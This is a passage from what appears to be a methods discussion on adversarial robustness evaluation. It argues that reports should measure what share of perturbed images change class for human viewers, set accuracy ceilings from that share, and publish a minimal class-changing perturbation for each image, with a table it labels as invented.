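The sample has to be fairly large. If 5 of 200 pictures change class, the share is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5.7%. If none change, the true share could still be about 1.5%. These intervals account only for sampling error. A better attack could raise the share by much more, as hand editing did for digits at 0.4, so the report should name every attack used and call the measured share a minimum.

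The shares belong beside the robust accuracy. An invented example for one model might look like this:

| L∞ budget | New class | Only unrecognisable | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 1% | 88% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 2% | 82% |
| 8/255 | 4% | 5% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 22% | 15% | 41% |

At 8/255, a classifier that always agreed with people would keep the original label throughout the budget for at most 96% of pictures. For another 5%, some perturbation leaves no right answer, so a reader might put the ceiling as low as 91%. The model scores 70%, well below either figure, so many real errors remain. At 16/255, the ceiling is at most 78%, and a score of 85% would suggest that the model ignores changes people can see.

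The tester should also publish the smallest perturbation known to change each picture's class. Others could then test each picture up to its own limit, and lower that limit if they find a smaller perturbation that changes the class. For the three invented photographs, the limits would be just under 6/255, 12/255 and 40/255, instead of 8/255 for all three.

A budget that preserves labels in testing may still be a poor one for training. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often on invariance examples, although those examples had larger perturbations than the networks had trained on. A report on a robust model should therefore also include the share of class-changed pictures to which the model gives the new human label.
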